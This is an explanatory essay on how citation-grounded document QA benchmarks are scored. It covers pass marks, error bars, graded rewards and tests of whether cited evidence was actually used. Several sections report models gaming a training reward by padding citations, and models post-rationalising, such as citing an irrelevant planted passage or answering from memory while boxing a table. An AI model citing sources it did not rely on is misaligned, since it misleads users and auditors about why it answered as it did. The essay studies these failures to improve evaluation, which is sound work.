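| Average quality | Pass rate | Gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2% | – |
| 2.5 | 7% | 4 points |
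| 3.0 | 16% | 9 points |
| 3.5 | 31% | 15 points |
| 4.0 | 50% | 19 points |

The model improves by the same amount at each step, but the pass rate rises more than four times as much in the last step as in the first. Someone who saw only the pass rates might think the model had suddenly learned to cite.

Researchers have also argued over this effect in work on *emergent abilities*, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as skills that small language models lack and that seem to appear suddenly once models pass a certain size. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that if the chance of correct reasoning rises smoothly with size, a score that accepts only fully correct output can still rise sharply. For example, if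 an answer has ten tokens and the model independently gets each one right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰. As p goes from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.98, the share of fully correct answers goes from 11% to 35% to 82%.

According to the replies, cut-offs can create jumps but don't explain all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice tests using the probability each model gave to the correct option, which has no cut-off. Performance still rose sharply once the models' training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random starting point. On addition problems, their results still formed separate clusters under a continuous score.

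*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that the sceptics' test for jumps also used a cut-off. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall short of it, although the rise from 20% to 90% is plainly a jump.

A large rise in SAA isn't by itself evidence of a new ability. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, SAA rose by 25 points, while average relevance rose by 11 and the average answer score by 16. Steady improvement would produce this pattern if it carried many responses over the two pass marks. A real change in how the model cites might also produce it, and the averages can't distinguish between the two explanations.

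A cut-off is easier to defend if it sits where the usefulness of a response changes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes a similar point when it treats the emergence debate as partly a question of what a metric means for mastery of a task. CiteVQA's cut-off meets this standard only loosely, since a grade of 3 can mean either missing evidence or just an untidy crop. Reporting pass rates at 3, 4 and 5 would show how much the results depend on the cut-off, without any new grading.

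### How much of a gap is chance

CiteVQA's questions are a sample of all the questions that people might ask about such documents, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. For a pass rate p on n independent questions, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

| Questions | Number | Margin near 50% | Margin near 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of CiteVQA | 1,897 | ±2.3 points | ±1.8 points |
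| The verified single-document set | 719 | ±3.7 points | ±2.9 points |
| Evidence in several documents | 423 | ±4.8 points | ±3.8 points |

These margins are slightly too small, because the questions aren't independent. The 1,897 questions come from 711 PDFs, and a model that can't read one badly scanned report will probably fail every question about it. In the extreme case, where all the questions on a document pass or fail together, CiteVQA would be as precise as a test of about 711 independent questions, and the margin near 50% would be 3.7 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a corrected formula for grouped questions, which uses the model's results to measure how correlated the scores within each group are.

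Running every question several times helps a little. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) splits each score into a part that depends on the question and a part that is noise. Repeated runs average out the noise, which matters for CiteVQA because the models ran at a temperature of 1.0, but they don't add questions to the sample. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, warns that counting repeats as new questions makes the error look smaller than it is.

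Comparing two models needs a margin for the difference between them. When both answer the same questions, it depends on how closely their results go together:

SE of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × ρ × SE_A × SE_B )

SE is the standard error, which is the margin divided by 1.96, and ρ is the correlation between the two models' results on individual questions. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so ρ is usually positive, which shrinks the margin. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* calls this a "free" gain in precision because it requires no extra questions.

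Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B leads Gemma-4-31B by 2.3 points of SAA on CiteVQA, but whether it is the best open model may depend on how strongly the two models' results are correlated. If the results were uncorrelated, the margin of error on the difference would be 2.6 points, so the lead could be due to chance. With a correlation of about 0.22 or more, the margin falls below 2.3 points. Ma and colleagues don't report the correlation, but they could compute it from the saved scores.

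Liu and colleagues did use paired tests. One, a McNemar test, compares Qwen3-VL-8B before and after they trained it to cite better, counting a response as a pass only if its answer and relevance grades are both at least 4. On 99 questions only the trained model passed, and on 40 only the untrained model did. The test excludes questions where both models had the same result, which leaves these 139. If training had made no difference, each would be equally likely to favour either model, and a split at least as uneven as 99 to 40 would have a probability of about 6 in 10 million.

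Pairing made that comparison more precise. Over the 716 questions judged for both versions, the gain is 8.2 points with a margin of 3.2, compared with 4.4 if the two sets of results were treated as unrelated. The implied correlation between the two versions' results is about 0.47, though two versions of one model are probably more alike than two models from different companies.

A leaderboard adds another problem because readers compare many models at once. CiteVQA's 20 models form 190 pairs. Even if all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would flag nine or ten pairs as different on average. The *evalci* library corrects for this with methods such as Holm's procedure, which first requires the smallest of the 190 p-values to be below 0.05 / 190, or about 0.00026.

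The same library calculates how many questions a comparison needs. By the standard formula, an unpaired comparison of models with pass rates near 50% has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 4.5 points on all of CiteVQA. On the 423 questions with evidence in several documents, the gap must be about 9.6 points for the same chance of detection, which makes much of the ranking on those questions unreliable.

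Pass marks make this worse because they discard useful information. If grades follow a bell curve and the pass mark is in the middle, detecting a small shift takes about 57% more questions with pass/fail scores than with the full grades.

### Grades instead of a pass mark

One graded alternative multiplies the two scores:

product = (Ans / 5) × (Rel / 5)

| Response | Average | Product | SAA, if recall is too low to pass |
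|---|---|---|---|
| Ans 5, Rel 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Ans 5, Rel 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Ans 3, Rel 3 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Ans 5, Rel 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Ans 5, Rel 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The product keeps the main advantage of SAA, because a good answer can't make up for worthless evidence. It also distinguishes a citation that narrowly misses from one that is far off. By this measure Model A scores 0.60 and Model B 0.52, so A is ahead again.

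The product also has drawbacks. A score of 0.60 could mean a perfect answer with flawed evidence or a flawed answer with perfect evidence, which are different problems for a reader. Multiplying grades also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5, and nothing in the judge's instructions supports that assumption.

Another approach lets the user decide how much the evidence should count. Nourbakhsh, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *Where is this coming from?*, propose a weighted average for questions about scanned pages:

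score = α × m + (1 − α) × g

Here m is how well the answer matches the reference answer, and g is how close the two are on the page. The model doesn't cite anything, so software searches the page for the answer's words and measures how far they are from the correct ones. If the two are in the same place, g is 1, and if the answer isn't on the page, g is close to 0. For text, m allows small spelling differences, but numbers have to be right.

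The choice of the weight α strongly affects the score. Nourbakhsh and colleagues set it to 0.25 for most of their tests, which gives location three times the weight of correctness. In one of their examples, the correct answer is "up to 12 milligrams", and a model misreads it as "up to 1z milligrams". The number is wrong, so m is 0, but the location is right, so g is 1 and the total is 0.75. That score may be reasonable for diagnosing a system that finds the right line but misreads it, though it is misleading for an answer that someone might use as a dose.

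In another example, a model gives the number from the row above the correct one. The paper's worked table lists a score of 0.01 for this answer, but applying the printed formula to the printed distance of 0.2 gives 0.58. Anyone adopting the score would need to find out which value is intended.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose 0.25 because, on a dataset called DUDE, it gave the highest scores to models whose stated confidence best matched their accuracy. They didn't base the choice on what readers need. They then took pairs of answers that their score and the standard spelling-based score ranked differently, and asked three researchers which answer was better. On all three datasets tested, the researchers preferred the answer that the new score ranked higher in most of the 180 cases where at least two of them agreed. This is good evidence against the spelling-based score, but it doesn't show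 that 0.25 is better than, say, 0.5.

Applying the same kind of weighting to CiteVQA's published averages shows how much the choice can matter.

| Weight on the answer | Qwen3.6-Plus | Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40.2 | 44.6 |
| 0.50 | 55.5 | 53.8 |
| 0.75 | 70.7 | 63.1 |

The ranking changes at a weight of about 0.43, so a bank and a search engine could reasonably choose weights on either side of that and disagree about which model is better. Readers can at least see that a weight is a choice. SAA's pass marks also determine which model ranks higher, but they look like part of the score's definition.

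The location score wouldn't work on CiteVQA because it needs a short answer copied from one place on the page. The simplest remedy there would be for benchmark makers to publish recall along with a 36-cell grid showing how many responses received each combination of answer and relevance grades. Readers could then compute the product, any weighted average, or the pass rate at any cut-off.

### Scoring each stage separately

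In DocScope, Feng and colleagues score pages, regions, facts and answers separately instead of giving a single score. They score regions and facts only on pages that the model found correctly, so a model that misses a page loses marks for the page, but not again for the regions and facts on it.

| Model | Page F1 (%) | Strict region F1 (%) | Consistent facts (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
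| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.6 | 39.7 | 68.7 | 78.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.0 | 42.9 | 77.4 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4 | 57.4 | 59.4 | 62.7 |

Each of these models leads on at least one measure. GPT-5.4 is the best at marking regions, but the facts it reports from the correct pages agree with the evidence less often than those of the other two. A developer could act on that, while a single low score would only show that something was wrong.

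The drawback is that each model's region score covers a different set of pages. Suppose a question needs four pages with one region on each. One model finds a single page and boxes its region perfectly, while a second model finds all four pages and boxes three regions.

| | Finds one page | Finds four pages |
|---|---|---|
| Regions covered on the pages it found | 1 of 1 (100%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Regions covered out of all those required | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

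The staged score is higher for the model that found a quarter of the evidence. This effect may inflate GPT-5.4's score, since GPT-5.4 found 72.4% of the required pages and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 90.1%. A crude adjustment, multiplying each model's strict region F1 by its page recall, cuts GPT-5.4's lead over Sonnet from 13 points to between 1 and 2.

Separate scores for each stage also can't show how often every stage is right on the same question, so Feng and colleagues still need the all-or-nothing chain for that. They add a middle category for partly reliable answers. Of GPT-5.4's correct answers, 29% had a complete chain, 52% were partly reliable and 19% were completely unreliable. A pass/fail score would combine the last two groups, though a reader could get some help from most of the partly reliable answers.

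### Pass/fail as a training reward

Developers can also use a joint score to train a model, and here a strict cut-off causes a practical problem. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a question, a reward scores each one, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Liu and colleagues used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others on the same question:

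advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If every attempt at a question fails, every reward is 0, so no attempt is better than the rest and the model learns nothing from that question. When Qwen3-VL-8B wrote coordinates, only 1.4% of its responses passed SAA. Liu and colleagues used eight attempts per question, and at that pass rate the chance that all eight fail is 0.986⁸, or 89%. The true share would be higher, because the few passes would cluster on the easier questions. When the model quoted its evidence instead, 22.4% of responses passed, and the same calculation gives 13%. This is one reason they trained the model on quotes.

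They also replaced the pass mark with a graded reward. A judge model, Qwen3.5-9B, separately grades the answer, the relevance of the evidence and the coverage of the evidence, each from 0 to 5.

reward = (a / 5) × (relevance + coverage) / 10

Here are four invented attempts at one question, all of which would fail SAA if none had enough recall.

| Answer | Relevance | Coverage | Reward | Advantage |
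|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −1.09 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.65 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | +0.22 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | +1.53 |

A pass/fail reward would treat all four attempts alike. The graded reward pushes the model towards the last one, even though it isn't good enough either. Liu and colleagues write that evidence earns reward only when the answer is correct, but this holds only in the extreme case. An answer graded 2 with perfect evidence earns 0.4, the same as a perfect answer whose evidence is graded 2 and 2.

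In the EvidenceRL study of medical and legal questions, Tamo and colleagues added the parts of the reward instead of multiplying them. Correct formatting gets up to 1 point, a correct answer up to 1, and well-supported reasoning up to 2. A wrong answer with fully supported reasoning can therefore get 3 points, while a correct answer whose reasoning contradicts the evidence gets about 2.

In a comparison on heart diagnoses, Llama-3.2-3B trained with rewards only for format and correctness reached an F1 of 0.575 for its diagnoses and an average support score of 0.564. Adding a reward for support raised the support score to 0.770 and lowered F1 to 0.545. That is still far above the untrained model's F1 of 0.370, so the loss was modest, but a developer who cares mainly about correct diagnoses might not want to accept it.

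### More citations or better ones

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 1,584 questions. Its SAA on the verified CiteVQA questions rose from 22.4% to 33.8%, but it cited more than twice as many blocks, with lower precision. At the number of citations it made before training, its recall was no higher than before.

This is unsurprising, because an extra quote can raise the coverage grade and the reward formula does not penalize it. Coverage was the grade that rose most during training, from 1.4 to 2.5. The share of crucial elements found rose by 11.9 points, of which 10.4 came from evidence for which no earlier quote had come close to the right block. On the 119 questions where the trained model did not cite more than before, its recall fell from 47.6% to 40.5%.

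Liu and colleagues reply that the extra citations are mostly useful. They point to the stricter pass rate from their paired test, which ignores recall and relies on a different judge from the one used in training. That rate still rose from 19.1% to 27.4%, which should not have happened if the extra citations were irrelevant.

This is a good reply to the charge of padding, but it doesn't show that all of the improvement is in the citations. Without the recall route, the share of correct answers with inadequate evidence fell from 50% to 42%. Combined with the pass rates, this implies that the share of answers that were correct rose from about 38% to 47%. If the evidence behind correct answers had stayed only as good as before, the pass rate would still have reached 23.6%. By this estimate, about 4.5 points of the 8.3-point gain come from more correct answers and 3.8 from better evidence.

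Some of the improvement in answers may only make up for the drop caused by requiring quotes. That requirement lowered the untrained model's average answer score by 6.2 points, and training raised it by 7.

It is also unclear whether the judge would still prefer the trained model if both versions cited equally often. Liu and colleagues ran the equal-number test only for overlap scores, and a judge shown four or five crops has more chances to find the evidence than one shown two. Showing the judge the shortened lists of citations would answer this. Adding a small penalty per quote to the reward would be a more direct fix and would need no extra labels. Since one more grade of coverage is worth 0.1 when the answer is perfect, a penalty of 0.02 would still reward a quote that supplies missing evidence but discourage one that adds nothing. All of these results come from a single training run on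 one model, so another run might strike a different balance between more citations and better ones.

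## Support is not proof of use

A response can pass Strict Attributed Accuracy even if its answer didn't depend on the cited region, because the score assesses only the finished response. A model that remembered a figure, or read it on another page, and then boxed the right table scores the same as one that read the table.

### A name planted in the wrong passage

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) is the published version of the paper with the Berlin example. It defines a citation as faithful if the model received the cited document, the document supports the claim, and the document had a causal effect on the claim. If the model takes an answer from memory and then finds a document to match, the paper calls this post-rationalisation.

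Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from this definition. In the first, someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, and the model should then change its statement or draw it from another source. In the second, someone adds an irrelevant document, and if the answer stays the same, the citations should too. They ran only the second test. They argue that the first would require a better understanding of how models reach their answers, since an unchanged answer could mean that the model had switched to another source.

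They tested Command-R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations, on real search questions:

1. The model answers a question from five Wikipedia passages and adds citations. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answers "Carl Weathers" and cites two passages.
2. The researchers add the cited words, in this case only the name, to the end of a passage that doesn't support the claim.
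3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage among its sources.
4. If the answer contains the same words, the researchers check whether the model cites the altered passage for them.

In this example, the altered passage was about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model cited it as a source for who played Apollo Creed.

| Passage that received the words | Answers that repeated the words | Answers that cited the altered passage |
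|---|---|---|
| A random passage | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The researchers also checked whether the altered passages contained enough information to answer the question. Given only the altered passage, the model produced the same words in 14% to 21% of cases. Given all the passages it had originally cited, it did so in 30% to 41%. This suggests that most of the altered passages probably didn't support the claim, although the low figure for the original passages shows that the answers were unstable.

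This is good evidence that Command-R+ often adds citations by matching words, but weaker evidence about where its answers come from. In the *Rocky* example, the model still cited the two original passages and may well have taken the name from them. The paper's summary that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness therefore overstates the result. The 57% is how often one model from 2024 cited a planted phrase in a relevant passage, not the share of its ordinary citations that are post-rationalised.

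### Changing the evidence and asking again

A more direct test changes the evidence itself. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, did this with questions about scientific papers:

1. Take a question, a paper and the passage that determines the answer. For example, the passage might state that three people labelled the data.
2. Change that fact, say from three to five, and update any other mention that depends on it. Leave the question and the rest of the paper alone.
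3. Check that the edited paper supports only the new answer.
4. Ask the model the question separately with each version.
5. Among the questions it answered correctly from the original, count how often it gives the old answer for the edited version. Xu and colleagues call this share evidence bypass.

They used the test to study distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". In the version they studied, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies better probabilities for each next token. The student was Qwen3-4B, an open model. All figures are percentages.

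| Training | Correct on the original | Correct on the edited version | Evidence bypass | Claims the source supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 69.8 |
| Ordinary distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 57.0 |
| Distillation on pairs of papers with different answers | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 | 65.4 |
| Distillation with the key passage shown to the teacher | 60.6 | 52.6 | 14.8 | 76.0 |

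Ordinary distillation made the student more accurate on the original papers but less responsive to changes in the evidence. A benchmark that scored only the original answers would have recorded an improvement. Each bypass rate covers only the questions that model answered correctly, so the two rates cover different sets of questions. This doesn't explain the increase, because bypass also rose as a share of all questions, from about 10% (0.201 × 49.0) to about 19% (0.358 × 52.4).

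Memory is a likely cause. Before distillation, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly the student preferred the original answer when it had not seen the paper. Distillation raised bypass by about 5 points for the quarter of questions with the weakest preference and by about 20 points for the quarter with the strongest. Rewording the evidence without changing its meaning made little difference to accuracy. When the researchers deleted the evidence, the student correctly declined to answer 22.0% of the time before distillation and 14.4% after.

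The share of supported claims rose whenever bypass fell, so a support score can sometimes be weak evidence of use. But Xu and colleagues edited the passages that annotators had marked, not those the model cited. Their test therefore shows whether a model follows the document, but would need a further step to show whether it relies on its own citations.

The same method could test whether GPT-5.4 took its contract answer from the correct table. The model gave the correct rate of $170 but boxed a table that lists $145. Suppose someone changes the $170 in the correct table to $173. If the answer changes to $173, the model read the correct table but boxed the wrong one. If the answer stays at $170, the model either remembered the rate or found it elsewhere in the contract. Changing the $145 in the boxed table should not change the answer in either case.

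### Random changes and duplicate passages

A changed answer isn't proof of use either, because models sometimes change their answers for no good reason. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, asked open models whether the facts of a human rights case showed a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention, on private life, and then asked the same about Article 3, on torture. Depending on the model, 31.0% to 58.6% of verdicts changed. But rewording the original question without changing its meaning also changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts, so instability may explain some of the changes seen when the articles were swapped.

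An unchanged verdict can also be correct, since the facts may violate neither article. The experiment used only 30 cases per model. Because the article was part of the question, the experiment tests whether a model responds to the legal question more than whether it relies on a source. It still shows why a test that alters evidence needs a control with a harmless change.

When two passages are duplicates, removing one may leave the answer unchanged even if the model used both. This problem also affects CiteVQA's masking trials. ContextCite, a 2024 method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, deals with it by removing random combinations of passages. According to De Grandis and colleagues, the method measures how the probability of the original response changes and fits a sparse linear model, which gives most passages a weight of zero. In this invented example, passages A and B both contain the answer.

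| Passages left in | Probability of the original answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 |
| A only | 0.88 |
| B only | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

Removing A alone lowers the probability by only 0.02. But averaged over the cases with and without B, the probability is 0.89 with A and 0.54 without it, so a linear fit gives A a weight of 0.35. B gets the same weight. The 0.20 that remains when both passages are removed could come from memory, guesswork or other parts of the document.

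A researcher could compare the passages with the highest weights to those the model cited. This would take a lot of compute for a 40-page PDF, because each combination of passages requires another run of the model. The comparison also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide for closed models.

### Documents the model may have seen before

CiteVQA filters out questions that a model can answer without a document, but the filter may miss some questions about documents the model has memorised. The contract question, for example, asks about rates under "our agreement" without naming the parties, so even a model that had memorised the contract couldn't identify the agreement from the question alone. Once it saw the pages, it might recognise the contract and recall the rates.

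This is plausible because most of the PDFs come from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers often use for training data. Ma and colleagues plan a private set of documents published after the models' training data ends.

Using new documents would prevent a model from answering from memory of the source. But the model could still answer from general knowledge, or read the answer in one place and cite another, so the evidence-altering test would still be useful.

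However, memory can't explain all the answers on CiteVQA. Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B's answers got much worse when Ma and colleagues shrank the page images, which should have mattered much less if the model had remembered every answer. Some answers therefore depend on the pages, but this result doesn't show which regions they depend on.

### Why better evidence goes with better answers

Ma and colleagues also grouped responses by evidence quality, which they defined as the higher of relevance and localisation recall on a scale of 0 to 100. Answer accuracy tended to rise with evidence quality above about 30, though unevenly. They suggest that locating evidence precisely may help a model reach its answer, not only justify it afterwards.

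Question difficulty could produce the same pattern. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. A model answers 90% of the easy questions correctly and cites good evidence for 80% of them. For the hard questions, it answers 50% correctly and cites good evidence for 20%. Within each group, whether an answer is correct is unrelated to whether its evidence is good. Easy questions account for 80% of the responses with good evidence, so accuracy among those responses is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. They account for only 20% of the responses with bad evidence, where accuracy is 58%. The gap is 24 percentage points, although citing had no effect on answering.

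Some of the correlation also comes from the scoring itself. The judge grades how well the crops support the answer, and a wrong answer is harder to support than a right one. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since knowing the answer makes it easier to find a passage that contains it.

Besides their test with the irrelevant documents removed, Ma and colleagues ran a similar one on single documents, giving models only the pages with the required evidence. These are the answer scores before and after in both tests.

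| Model | Whole document → required pages | Several documents → relevant document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 79.3 → 84.6 | 73.1 → 81.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.3 → 79.9 | 67.6 → 72.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.2 → 75.2 | 58.4 → 68.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.0 → 71.1 | 53.3 → 66.7 |

Every score rose, by 2.0 to 13.4 points. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the input. It suggests that searching a long input limits how well these models answer, but a shorter input also has fewer misleading passages and less text to read. The researchers, not the models, located the evidence, so the gains don't show what would happen if the models got better at citing.

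The small gains for single documents suggest that a model's answers depend only loosely on the pages it cites. When given the whole document, Qwen3.5-9B cited just 33.6% of the pages that contained crucial evidence. If it could answer only from pages it cited, supplying the right pages should have raised its answer score a great deal, but the score rose by only 2.0 points. It must often have answered correctly while citing the wrong pages.

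Training a model to cite better is a more direct test. When De Grandis and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on DocAttriBench, its average box F1 over the seven source datasets rose from 14.9% to 65.6%, but its average answer accuracy fell from 59.6% to 58.5%. The training may have harmed answers in some other way, hiding a benefit from better citation, and the model had only one page to search. Still, if accurate citation were an important step towards a correct answer, such a large improvement in citing should have improved the model's answers somewhat.

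### Locating evidence without answering

Besides the main DocAttriBench test and the version that supplies the correct answer, De Grandis and colleagues ran a version in which the model receives only the question and must draw the box without writing an answer. The table gives the average box F1, in percent, over the seven datasets.

| Model | Answer and locate | Locate, given the answer | Locate without answering |
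|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 7.9 | 26.1 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.9 | 29.1 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40.4 | 46.8 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training | 65.6 | 52.2 | 53.6 |

When the researchers supply the answer, the model looks for a region to box only afterward, so it can't have derived the answer from that region. Yet the three untrained models draw more accurate boxes this way than when they answer for themselves. An accurate box is therefore not evidence that the answer came from the region inside it.

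Tests in which models locate evidence without answering also suggest that support is not proof of use, though less conclusively. The smallest model finds the evidence about three times as often when it doesn't also have to write an answer, but it may still work out the answer internally before drawing the box. The trained model does best when it answers and locates together, so the two tasks don't always interfere with each other.

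### When support is enough

Someone checking a single answer may not care how the model reached it. If an auditor finds the stated figure in the cited table, the table is a good reason to accept the figure, even if the model got it from its training data instead. The same applies to a lawyer confirming that a judgment contains a quotation. Support is enough for this kind of checking, provided the cited region contains everything that matters.

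That condition can fail when a document contains conflicting evidence. Suppose an amendment at the end of the contract replaces the rates in the table. A model that had already reached the answer $170 could cite the table and omit the amendment. A reader who looked only at the crop would see the $170 and accept it. They would have to search the rest of the contract to catch the error.

Whether a model used the evidence it cites also matters for predicting how it will perform on other documents. A bank might test a model on published annual reports, find that its citations are good, and then give it unpublished accounts. If the model had relied on memory for the published reports, the test would overstate how well it reads. Revised documents carry a similar risk, because the model may repeat last year's figure after this year's report has changed it.

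A citation may also be meant to explain a decision. If an insurer's model recommends rejecting a claim and cites an exclusion clause, the customer needs to know whether the clause was the real reason. The clause might justify the rejection even if the recommendation depended on something else, such as the customer's address. Checking the clause can't reveal this, but changing the address and asking the model again would test for it.

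Wallat and colleagues propose that a model answering from memory should either give "model memory" as its source or cite nothing. This would be more honest than citing a document that merely matches the answer, but it would work only if the model could tell where its answer came from. A model that cites Nixon's speech for the cast of *Rocky* probably can't reliably tell.
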